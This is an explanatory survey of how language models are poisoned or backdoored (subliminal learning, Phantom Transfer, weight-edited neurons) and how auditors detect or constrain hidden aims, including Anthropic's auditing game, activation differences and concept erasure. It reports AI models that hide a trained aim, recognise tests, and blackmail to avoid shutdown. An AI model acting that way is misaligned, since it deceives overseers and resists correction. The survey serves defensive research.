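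As Nief and colleagues conclude, these results show that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to plant a trait. But an artifact can still do harm, since many developers use LoRA. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the study could not explain the reliable results that Cloud and colleagues got with GPT models. The dependence on the prompt can also hide a slant. An auditor who tested the rank 32 student without a system prompt would measure 12.9% and might see little wrong, while users with the usual prompt would get 50.4%.

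A related attack does cross between model families. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to a dataset of ordinary questions and short answers. They tried to make models favour one of four targets (the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan, Catholicism or Stalin), although the answers no longer mentioned the target. The attack worked for nearly every combination of two teachers, four students and the four targets. In a further test with data from a Gemma 3 teacher, Qwen3 14B named Reagan as its favourite in 96% of answers, Llama 3.1 8B in 74% and Gemma 4 12B in only 6%. The Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models never named him after training on clean data.

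Draganov and colleagues then tested eleven ways of cleaning the data, and none reliably stopped the attack. One used a second model to paraphrase every answer, and another used a filter that had a full description of the attack and its target. A classifier trained on labelled samples sorted new ones into five groups with only about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Audits of the finished models sometimes detected the attack, but did worse when the model showed the liking only after a password.

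The study has two large gaps. Nearly all the main experiments used entirely poisoned data, but few attackers would control a whole dataset. The researchers also measured success mostly by asking models to name a favourite, but Kocielnik and colleagues' risk-taking experiments showed that a model's reports about itself can change while its choices stay the same. It would take a sensitivity audit of the poisoned models to find out whether a preference for Reagan changes any of their decisions.

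Defenders have since made some progress in examining training data. In November 2026, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda reported in *GhostBusters* a method that identifies the hidden trait in the *Phantom Transfer* data without knowing it in advance. They tested it on poisoned data paired with clean data from the same teacher. A developer who buys training data would rarely have the matching clean data.

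### Poisoned documents and seeded websites

An attacker who can only publish text, and can't supply a whole dataset, may still be able to plant a backdoor in a large language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on data containing malicious documents. The models had from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and their training data ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number of malicious documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant, although the largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest. Fine-tuning showed the same pattern.

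Draganov and colleagues found the opposite for their attack. The share of poisoned examples mattered, not the number, since mixing 2,000 with 3,000 clean examples worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. The two attacks have different goals, which may explain the conflict. A backdoor responds to a trigger that clean data seldom contains, so clean data does little to weaken it. A general favourable slant affects many ordinary answers, so every clean example can weaken it. If this explanation is right, a small campaign could plant a trigger in a large model but would struggle to change how the model generally portrays a country or firm. Nobody has tested this explanation by comparing both attacks in the same models.

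States may already be trying to influence models through web text. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, in about a third of its tests. A later audit in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found such claims in only about 5% of answers, and suggested that the network's pages appeared mainly when reliable outlets had barely covered the subject.

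Neither result shows that the websites changed any model's weights. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a chatbot could repeat a false claim because its search had just returned a page containing it. A better test would be to turn off web search and compare models whose training data ended before the campaign with models whose data ended after it, using claims that appeared only on the network's sites. Even then, a repeated false claim about one event wouldn't show a general bias towards Russia.

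Someone who can modify a model's stored weights can plant a backdoor without any training data. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes a backdoor that the researchers planted by changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, without retraining the model. The agent passed standard safety tests but ran an attacker's command when the trigger appeared, which in one demonstration was a change of date. Microsoft had not seen criminals use the technique, which requires access to the weights, for example through a compromised account or storage system.

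### Four teams and one planted aim

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the best-known test of whether people can find a planted aim. One group of researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden aim, and four teams who didn't know the aim investigated the model. The test is much like the contest proposed earlier for weighing attack against defence.

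The hidden aim involved reward models, which score answers during post-training as a stand-in for human judgement. The trainers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude about all 52 through made-up documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of them, and it exploited the other five too. The only link between these behaviours was the belief that reward models score them highly, so the trainers concluded that Claude had learned a general aim of scoring well with reward models. They also trained it never to reveal this aim.

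After a period of open investigation, each team received one example of the model's odd behaviour. They had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours that had the same cause. The teams tried several approaches:

- They chatted with the model and catalogued its quirks. When they asked about the chocolate in a sushi recipe, it vaguely answered that chocolate added depth of flavour.
- They asked it to rate its own traits, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy.
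- They wrote the beginning of an answer for it, as if it were making private notes about what to leave out. It sometimes continued by mentioning reward models.
- They used sparse autoencoders to look for suspicious features.

Three of the four teams found the aim. Each discovered the small part of the training data that described the invented errors, and could then read the full list or ask the model for it. The team that failed had no access to the training data. This suggests that access to the data was decisive, but the teams' access to the model also varied, and four teams are too few to separate the two effects. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. It also notes that a real model's faults may not come from a small set of documents that fully explains them.

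The fastest team won after one researcher had worked for 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the features that became active. This is weaker evidence than it first seemed that the method had extracted a secret from the model, because an ordinary search of the training data with the same sentence found the crucial documents equally well. The search worked because both the sentence and the documents were about AI systems misbehaving.

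The autoencoder was more useful when the checker had only a strange answer to start from. Searching the data with a chocolate omelette recipe returns more recipes, but while the model wrote the recipe, the autoencoder's features for reward-model errors were active alongside its features for cooking. Switching the error features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add the chocolate, which is better evidence than their activity alone.

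### Comparing a model with its earlier self

A checker who has a copy of the model from before fine-tuning can look at what the fine-tuning changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that the change can be readable even in text unrelated to the fine-tuning:

1. Run 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through both models.
2. At a middle layer, subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's for each of the first five tokens.
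3. Average the differences over all the samples.
4. Convert each average difference into the words it most strongly suggests, or add a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations and read what the model writes.

The two-activation example shows why this can work. Suppose the average activation for texts about cooking is (1.0, 1.0) in the original model and (1.3, 1.4) in the fine-tuned one. The difference, (0.3, 0.4), is half the party direction, (0.6, 0.8). Fine-tuning has shifted the activations towards one party even though the texts aren't about politics.

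The researchers tested 33 models, with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, that they or others had fine-tuned for research. Some had learned false facts, some gave bad advice, and some hid a secret word. One was a Qwen model that had picked up a preference for cats from training only on numbers, like the student models of Cloud and colleagues. Reading those numbers would not have revealed the preference, but the model's difference pointed to "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers amplified the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began to write about a cosy coffee for cat lovers.

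The researchers also gave the results to an AI agent that had to work out what each model had learned. Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, it was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

These models may be unusually easy to interpret. Nearly all their training examples shared one subject, such as cakes or cats, and the paper suggests that the models overfitted and learned to represent that subject whatever the input. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace, but sometimes made the intended lesson harder to learn. Ordinary post-training covers many subjects, so an aim learned that way could leave a much fainter trace. The method also needs the earlier model, and it can't find a slant which that model already had.

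### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used a method that doesn't require an earlier copy. They trained two modified copies of a model, called the verbalizer and the reconstructor. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. They measured accuracy as the share of variation explained, like the R² of the Atari probes, and the finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

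This score doesn't require the descriptions to be meaningful, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. The researchers therefore began by training both on readable summaries of text. Later they paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French. These changes would probably have destroyed a code hidden in the exact wording, but the reconstructions got only slightly worse.

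Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of the tool on the Haiku model from the auditing game, this time with an AI agent as the auditor. The agent found the hidden aim in 12% to 15% of attempts without any training data. Agents with other tools, including sparse autoencoders, succeeded less than 3% of the time. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and read a description that linked this to known errors in reward models.

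This is an advance on the 2025 contest, where the team without training data failed. But the agent still missed the aim at least 85% of the time, in a model that Anthropic's researchers knew to be faulty. The choice of layer also mattered, since descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual quirks but not reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the old rules undervalued it. The change may be fair, but it could also favour their own tool, so a blind regrading under the old rules would be a useful check.

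The tool improved agents' results when they could search the full training data, but not when they could search only the data from before post-training. That data contained the made-up documents, and simple searches worked well on it. An auditor with a good idea of where to look may not need the tool.

The descriptions also contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. But they could check only claims about the text the model had read, and a claim about the model's intentions can't be checked against that text.

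The researchers therefore looked for other evidence. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from slight cues that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. Because this fault was an accident rather than a test, the case is better evidence that the tool can help with real problems.

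The descriptions can also suggest that a model has recognised a test even when it doesn't say so. Anthropic found such signs in 16% of trials that tested whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, and on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The figure was below 1% for conversations with real users who had agreed to share their data. The researchers counted a conversation if any one of 50 sampled tokens showed a sign, so these percentages are not the model's own estimate of whether it faces a test. But the difference between tests and real use matters to auditors, because a model that recognises an audit might behave differently during it.

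Running the tool on every token of a long conversation is impractical because it has to write a description of about 500 tokens for each activation. A checker therefore has to guess which tokens to read. Training the tool also takes a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, it took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors, not counting the first stage.

### Looking for a trigger

A backdoor is harder to find than an aim that affects everyday answers. If a model misbehaves only when an invoice contains a certain code, the checker has to find that code or some other trace of the backdoor.

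*Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a scanner that relies on three signs of a backdoor. First, models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner can extract fragments of them. Second, a trigger changes how the model distributes its attention and makes its output much less random. Third, rough versions of the trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't need the exact wording. It ranks suspicious phrases without knowing the backdoor in advance, but it needs the model's files. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same output, which would not be the case for a secretly loyal model that adapts its behaviour to each situation.

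Another approach starts from the harmful action and works backwards to the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for steering vectors that make a model carry out a known backdoor action, then compared those vectors with autoencoder features to guess what the trigger meant, such as "the year is 2028". Even knowing which action to look for, they recovered triggers only in toy cases and failed in more realistic ones.

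A user might settle for switching the backdoor off without finding it. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to eight billion weights. They were concerned about the more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, with "abliterated" in their names. People have altered these models to stop them refusing requests, and someone could have added a backdoor at the same time.

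Harabor and colleagues steered the models along a direction from earlier Anthropic work, in which a probe built from a few general questions had detected backdoored behaviour. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering in random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without damaging the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who already knew the trigger would have little need for it. They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers.

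The study is small, and larger models may respond differently. The probe may have detected only a by-product of the backdoor. If so, removing that by-product would leave the backdoor working.

### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a planted aim. The auditor uses a method that finds such aims 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the chance falls only to 0.10 × 0.85 / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) = 8.6%. A method that found such aims 75% of the time would reduce it to 2.7%.

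Nobody knows how often auditors would find a hidden aim in a real model. Three of the four human teams succeeded, but they knew that something was wrong with their model and received an example of its behaviour. The contest also included no unaltered models, so we can't tell from it how often the teams would have reported an aim that wasn't there. A fair trial would mix altered and unaltered models and let the auditors conclude that a model is unaltered.

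The test aims were probably easier to find than real ones would be. Researchers planted them, usually with narrow training that leaves a strong trace, and the Haiku model was even trained on documents that described and explained its quirks. Someone who wanted to favour a supplier in secret would have no reason to include an explanation. An aim could also arise without anyone planting it, from many small rewards that no single document describes. Checkers were able to trace the accidental fault behind the Russian answers, but that fault was easy to notice.

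An inactive trigger can defeat any method that reads activations. For example, a model could have one extra unit that outputs zero unless an invoice contains the code. On every other input, the model's activations would be identical to a clean model's, so even accurate probes, activation differences and written descriptions would not reveal the trigger. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model may be unable to describe its own trigger even when other tools can detect it.

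Microsoft researchers who planted extra neurons in a model's weights found that advanced AI agents could spot suspicious edits when asked to look, but that reliable detection required a comparison with the original weights, Help Net Security reports. Legitimate fine-tuning tends to change weights broadly, while the planted neurons showed up as large changes in a few places. A backdoor planted through training data might spread its changes more widely and be harder to distinguish from normal fine-tuning. If the backdoor entered during the original training, the reference copy contains it too, so the comparison won't reveal it.

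## Constraining what representations hold and do

Audits miss many biases and hidden aims, so developers also try to limit in advance what a model's representations contain or how they can affect its outputs. They can do this by changing the training data, fine-tuning, or network design, by editing the finished model, or by putting a separate checker between the model and the world. Several of these limits can fail while the model's everyday answers still look right.

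### Training on texts about well-behaved AIs

A base model learns how AI systems are expected to behave from science fiction, news reports and papers on AI safety, many of which describe machines that deceive people or seize power. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether these texts affect a model's own choices. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. For two more, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, about an AI in high-stakes situations. The AI behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

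Each model then chose between two actions in 4,174 scenarios. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before any post-training.

| Training data | Scenarios that the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
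| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The last column is the better evidence, because the researchers generated thousands of documents for each scenario in the first group and none for those in the second. Adding good examples worked better than removing discussion of AI.

The effect persisted after post-training on conversations and human preferences. When the system prompt included instructions to behave well, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also ended up behaving better than the one trained on ordinary text, which is hard to explain if models simply imitate the AIs described in their training data.

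The added documents lowered average scores on seven ability tests from 49% to 45–47%. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so part of that drop may be due to chance.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests the same documents in a more realistic setting. The researchers added them to a model about the size of o4-mini during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and then trained the model to reason about maths and code. On the original two-option scenarios, the good documents still helped and the bad ones still hurt, but by less. In a varied set of chat tests, models given either kind of document generally behaved similarly, and as well as or better than models given none. When the models worked as agents, average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make AI misbehaviour a more prominent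 subject in the model, which then learns good behaviour more easily.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report much better results at Anthropic. They trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs that act admirably. In a test where an AI can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

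Two differences may explain the conflict with OpenAI's results. Anthropic's documents described a character and the reasons for its choices, while OpenAI's mostly described an AI choosing one of two actions. Anthropic's reinforcement learning also targeted harmlessness, whereas OpenAI's deliberately excluded safety training. Training models on each set of documents, then applying each kind of reinforcement learning, would show which difference matters.

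Another of Anthropic's experiments supports including reasons in training examples. Training a model on examples of an AI declining to misbehave, in scenarios much like those in the test, reduced its misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training it on examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

### When later examples point the other way

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models could adopt different values after identical fine-tuning if they had first been trained on different documents about how they should behave. The documents can therefore determine which values a model learns when the fine-tuning examples are consistent with more than one set. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how robust this effect is.

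Their models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world. Some models were first trained on documents about dispatchers who followed a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximised profit. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice, and tested them on assignments where the motives conflicted. A model with 110 billion weights followed the charter 90% of the time after training on the charter documents, and chose profit 92% of the time after training on the profit documents.

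The charter model's rate fell from 90% to 13% when 164 of the fine-tuning examples were replaced with ones in which profit took priority. Fewer than 100,000 tokens of examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents.

The comparison makes the documents look weaker than they are. The 164 examples were 2% of the fine-tuning data, but no others distinguished the motives, and all 164 favoured profit. Still, a company's records could easily have the same flaw. If a purchasing assistant learns from past orders, and the few disputed ones all went to a manager's favourite supplier, it may learn to favour that supplier too.

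Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, offer a mathematical reason why training may settle on the wrong rule. In one form of Bayesian inference, the data favour whichever solution has the lower value of

nℓ + λ log n

where n is the number of examples, ℓ is the solution's average error and λ measures its complexity. Suppose "choose firm A" has an average error 0.01 higher than a full comparison of suppliers, but a complexity 10 lower. With 1,000 examples, the crude rule loses 10 points on error and gains 69 on simplicity, so it wins. With 10,000 examples, it loses 100 and gains 92, and the full comparison wins. If both rules fit every example equally well, the simpler one wins however many examples there are. Ordinary training isn't exactly Bayesian, so this is a plausible mechanism and not a prediction about any particular model.

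The change that Baines and colleagues had caused did not show in conversation, where the model that now chose profit explained and endorsed the charter about as often as the model that followed it. The charter documents also only partly helped with rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. In an experiment where every fine-tuning example favoured the charter but the examples illustrated only five of its seven clauses, the largest model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not been given the documents.

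The researchers used artificial tasks and mostly one training run per condition, and they note that AI companies may have better methods. Their results are good evidence that a developer has to repeat the test after all later training, using cases where the intended motive and the likely alternatives lead to different decisions.

### Adding a trait during training to keep it out

Fine-tuning can give a model unwanted traits along with useful skills. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed a way to prevent this. A persona vector is a direction that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automatic procedure can find the vector from a written description of the trait.

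Developers can subtract the vector while the finished model runs, but they can also add it during fine-tuning, which is called preventative steering:

h ← h + αv

Here v is the trait's vector and α sets the strength. Suppose a model's sycophancy score is 1 and it would need a score of 3 to reproduce a set of flattering examples. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the score reaches 3. If the developer uses the vector to add 2 to the score throughout training, the weights don't need to change to raise it. When the developer removes the vector before release, the score returns to 1. Subtracting the vector during training would instead make the weights change more to compensate, which would strengthen the trait.

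Real models follow this arithmetic only loosely. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on examples that contained either sycophancy or hallucination, meaning made-up facts. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as they changed the strength of preventative steering, but the steering only partly suppressed the traits. Sycophancy fell from between 89% and 100% without steering to 28% in Llama 3.1 8B, 60% in Qwen2.5 7B and 76% in Qwen2.5 14B.

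The method was aimed at preventing hallucination, but it also changed the models' compliance with harmful requests from the HarmBench test, as the table shows.

| Model | Hallucination left at full strength | Harmful compliance without steering | Harmful compliance at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

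The vector for hallucination therefore reduced harmful compliance much more than it reduced hallucination. Harmful compliance probably fell partly because the vector restored refusals that fine-tuning on the hallucination examples seems to have weakened. The vector for sycophancy, by contrast, raised Llama's harmful compliance from 8.2% to 11.9%. For Qwen2.5 14B, it caused no change on HarmBench but raised compliance with unsafe requests on another test, XSTest, from 42% to 59%.

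Tang and colleagues ran each setting once and tested strengths only up to 3. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that a strength of 5 worked better than 1 in its own experiments, so Tang and colleagues may have underestimated how far the method can suppress a trait. Higher strengths could also increase side effects.

The developer also has to know which trait to prevent and be able to find its direction. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure fails for some traits, although a vector from a related fine-tuned model can sometimes work instead. A simpler alternative is to ask for the trait in the training prompt and omit that request during use. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found no significant loss on two tests of knowledge and a slight but not significant increase in harmful answers.

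### Training towards human judgements of similarity

Another approach is to make the whole arrangement of a model's representations more like a person's. If a robot loses points for stealing sweets, it should also become less likely to shoplift, but whether it does depends on how close together its representations place the two acts. In the simplest case, with one past example, the predicted score of a new act is the example's score multiplied by the similarity between the acts. If stealing sweets scores −2, the predicted score for shoplifting is −1.6 at a similarity of 0.8 and −0.2 at a similarity of 0.1.

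*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions. People rated the actions on ten values, such as honesty and fairness, and rated how similar the actions were to each other. The researchers gave simple learning programs a fixed table of similarities, taken from people or from one of many language models. Each program learned from the ratings of 25 actions and then chose among the other 25.

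Programs with more human-like tables generally chose better among the new actions. The correlation between human-likeness and the average score was 0.63 for morality and 0.35 for fairness. More human-like tables did not help programs predict how difficult people would find an action, probably because that varies so much between people.

The claim that human-like representations also make learning safer has weaker support. For morality, programs with more human-like tables made slightly more bad choices while learning, but fewer afterwards. When nine language models played the game directly, the correlation with the average score was only 0.1, partly because these models made few bad choices anyway.

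Unlike Wynn and colleagues, Muttenthaler and colleagues trained vision models to have human-like representations, in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (*Nature*, 2025). They first adjusted one model to agree with a large collection of human choices about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They then used that model to label a much larger set of pictures, and trained other models on the labelled set. The retrained models matched human judgements more closely and became better at learning categories from a few examples and at handling unfamiliar kinds of picture.

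Models with human-like vision could therefore also be more capable, but neither study shows that human-like vision removes a value skew. It may preserve the skew, because people's similarity judgements could carry the same associations that word embeddings learned from their writing. A model that learns users' values faster will also do so when the user is prejudiced. The choice of raters also matters, because the model could learn their associations, and Wynn and colleagues used only English speakers in the United States.

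Later training may also undo the resemblance. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models matched people's behaviour better than their post-trained versions did in nearly every case. The study measured only behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the representations also changed.

### Decisions that pass through named concepts

A developer can also build limits into the network itself. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues split a network into two parts. The first part scores each input on concepts that people named, and the second makes its decision from those scores alone. For a lender, the concepts might be late payments, income and current debt. If a loan officer sees that the network has wrongly scored an applicant high for late payments, they can correct the score and get a new decision.

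Koh and colleagues used this design to identify 200 species of bird from 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. An ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the birds. The bottleneck network misidentified 19.9% when the researchers trained its two parts together, and about 24% when they trained them separately. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck network was no less accurate than an ordinary one.

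The bottleneck is supposed to keep out anything people haven't named, but concept scores can carry more than their names suggest. Suppose two applicants, a man and a woman, both deserve scores of 0.70 for late payments and 0.70 for high debt. Training the parts together might produce these scores instead:

| Applicant | Late payments | High debt | First score minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.72 | 0.68 | +0.04 |
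| Woman | 0.68 | 0.72 | −0.04 |

All four scores look right because each is close to 0.70. But the second part of the network can multiply the difference by 25 and get +1 for the man and −1 for the woman. The decision then depends on gender, even though gender isn't on the list. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) showed that this kind of leakage happens in practice. Leakage may also explain part of the accuracy that the bird network gained when its two parts trained together.

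Rounding the scores to yes or no before they reach the second part would close this channel, because both applicants would score yes on both concepts. But the network would then treat scores of 0.51 and 0.99 alike, which can make its decisions worse. Rounding also can't remove information that a concept itself carries. If "works part-time" is on the list and most part-time applicants are women, the decision can still depend partly on gender.

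Language models are harder to build this way, because nobody can list every concept needed to write ordinary text. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) therefore gave their text generator an extra channel for information that the named concepts don't cover, and added a training step to keep information about the named concepts out of it. In 2026, the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights that combines many concepts named in advance, a larger number of unnamed concepts that it found during training, and a remainder that neither group covers. Someone checking the model can see how much each named concept contributed to a word, but a bias could be in the unnamed concepts or the remainder.

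*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a coarser limit of this kind, which confines dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both useful and harmful applications) to modules that an operator can switch off. This method suits a body of dangerous knowledge better than a skew in values, because a skew may affect how a model writes about almost everything.

### Erasing a concept from a finished model

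After a model is trained, a developer can try to delete a concept from its activations. The oldest method is projection, which subtracts the part of an activation that lies along a direction representing the concept, as researchers did with gender in word embeddings. Whether this works depends on which direction the developer chooses.

In the earlier example, the first activation mixes party with topic and the second holds topic alone. Texts from the two parties with a topic signal of 3 produce (4, 3) and (2, 3). The best probe for party has the direction (1, −1).

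| Method | Text from the first party | Text from the second party |
|---|---|---|
| No change | (4, 3) | (2, 3) |
| Remove the probe's direction | (3.5, 3.5) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| Remove the difference between party averages | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| LEACE | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |

Removing the probe's direction stops that probe from working but leaves a difference between the parties that a new probe could partly use. Removing the direction between the two averages removes the party signal, but also removes the topic signal from the first activation. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) removes only the party signal.

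Belrose and colleagues introduced it in *LEACE: Perfect Linear Concept Erasure in Closed Form* (2023). For two groups whose averages differ by δ, the method changes an activation x to

x − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where m is the average of all activations and Σ describes how they vary together. The fraction estimates how much of the group difference is present in x, after allowing for other signals such as topic. Of all the linear edits that make the two averages equal, this one changes the activations least on average.

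If two groups have the same average activation, a linear probe trained with one of the usual losses cannot use the activations to lower its loss. The probe scores an activation x as w·x + b, so the groups' average scores differ by w·δ, where δ is the difference between their average activations. If δ is zero, both groups have the same average score, s. Researchers normally train probes with convex losses, for which the average loss over a range of scores is never lower than the loss at their average. A probe that always gave the score s would therefore do at least as well.

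The argument doesn't cover other kinds of probe. Suppose that one group's activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the other's are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), so LEACE has nothing to remove. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for the first group and −1 for the second, which identifies the group every time. The later layers of a language model aren't linear and could learn to do something similar. (A straight line can even sort three of these four points correctly. The guarantee concerns the loss used in training, not every count of right answers.)

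Belrose and colleagues also used erasure to remove the distinction between nouns, verbs and other parts of speech from every layer of several language models. The models became much worse at predicting text, whereas erasing the same amount of random information made little difference. This shows that the models used the erased information, and that removing a concept a model relies on can impair the model.

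Erasing gender or race can also make decisions worse. A translator working from English into French often needs to know whether "the doctor" is a man or a woman. The formula doctors use to estimate kidney function from a blood test includes the patient's sex, because the normal result differs between men and women. It also included race until American kidney specialists dropped that term in 2021. Erasing both concepts from a medical model would remove the useful adjustment for sex along with the disputed one for race.

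Erasure also equalises the average of every other linear signal across groups. If men in a bank's data have more late payments on average than women, erasing gender will shift the late-payment signal too, and the model will underestimate the risk for some men. Someone has to judge beforehand whether such a difference is relevant to the decision.

Even when a concept is completely erased at one layer, later layers can sometimes recompute it from other tokens. Anyone who controls the running model can also leave the eraser out or use the same operation for another purpose. People made many of the "abliterated" models mentioned earlier by finding the direction for refusing requests and projecting it out.

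### Proofs about a world that people have described

All these methods try to change what is inside the network. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose leaving the network as it is and checking its actions against a description of the world that people can inspect. The proposal has three parts:

- A world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
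- A safety specification, which defines the effects that people will accept.
- A verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, showing that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

For a delivery robot, the specification might limit the chance of hitting a pedestrian to one in a million per trip, with separate limits for people on foot and people in wheelchairs. If the verifier can't show that a planned route meets both limits, the robot has to choose another route or stop. Bias in how the network represents wheelchair users would matter less, because the check doesn't rely on that representation.

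Researchers have already proved properties of small networks in well-described settings. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues examined 45 networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 hidden units. They proved, for example, that some of these networks would never recommend a turn in certain defined situations. "Treats suppliers fairly" is much harder to express in numbers than the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and a general assistant faces far more situations than a collision-avoidance system does.

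The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the world model. In the earlier skidding example, the simulator put the risk at 1% when it was really 5%. A verifier using that simulator could correctly prove that fast driving meets a limit of 2%, even though the real risk is above the limit. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, and that nobody has models or data detailed enough to support strong guarantees about complicated real situations.

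Dalrymple and colleagues allow for an imperfect world model, which can contain probabilities and several possibilities where people are unsure. This makes a proof more trustworthy but harder to obtain, so a cautious system will be less capable because it will refuse many actions that would have been safe. The proposal is most convincing for narrow systems whose surroundings engineers already know how to model, such as power grids and factory machines.

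The British research agency ARIA has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that aims to develop the necessary tools. So far, proofs exist only for systems much simpler than a general-purpose language model.

### Choosing a constraint and checking that it held

A developer can combine these limits, for example by training on documents about good conduct and then checking the finished system's actions from outside. Each limit needs a test that it was not trained or designed to pass.

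| Constraint | Faults it addresses | Access needed | Test that it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents about good conduct | Bad expectations about how an AI behaves, and motives that later examples leave open | The training data and the training process | After all later training, give the model decisions in which the intended motive and its rivals conflict |
| Preventative steering | A known trait that fine-tuning would add | The weights and activations during fine-tuning | Remove the vector, then measure the trait in real tasks and run several tests of refusal |
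| Training towards human similarity judgements | Poor generalisation from a few examples of people's values | The training process and many human judgements | Use new cases, and have people outside the original group of raters judge the decisions |
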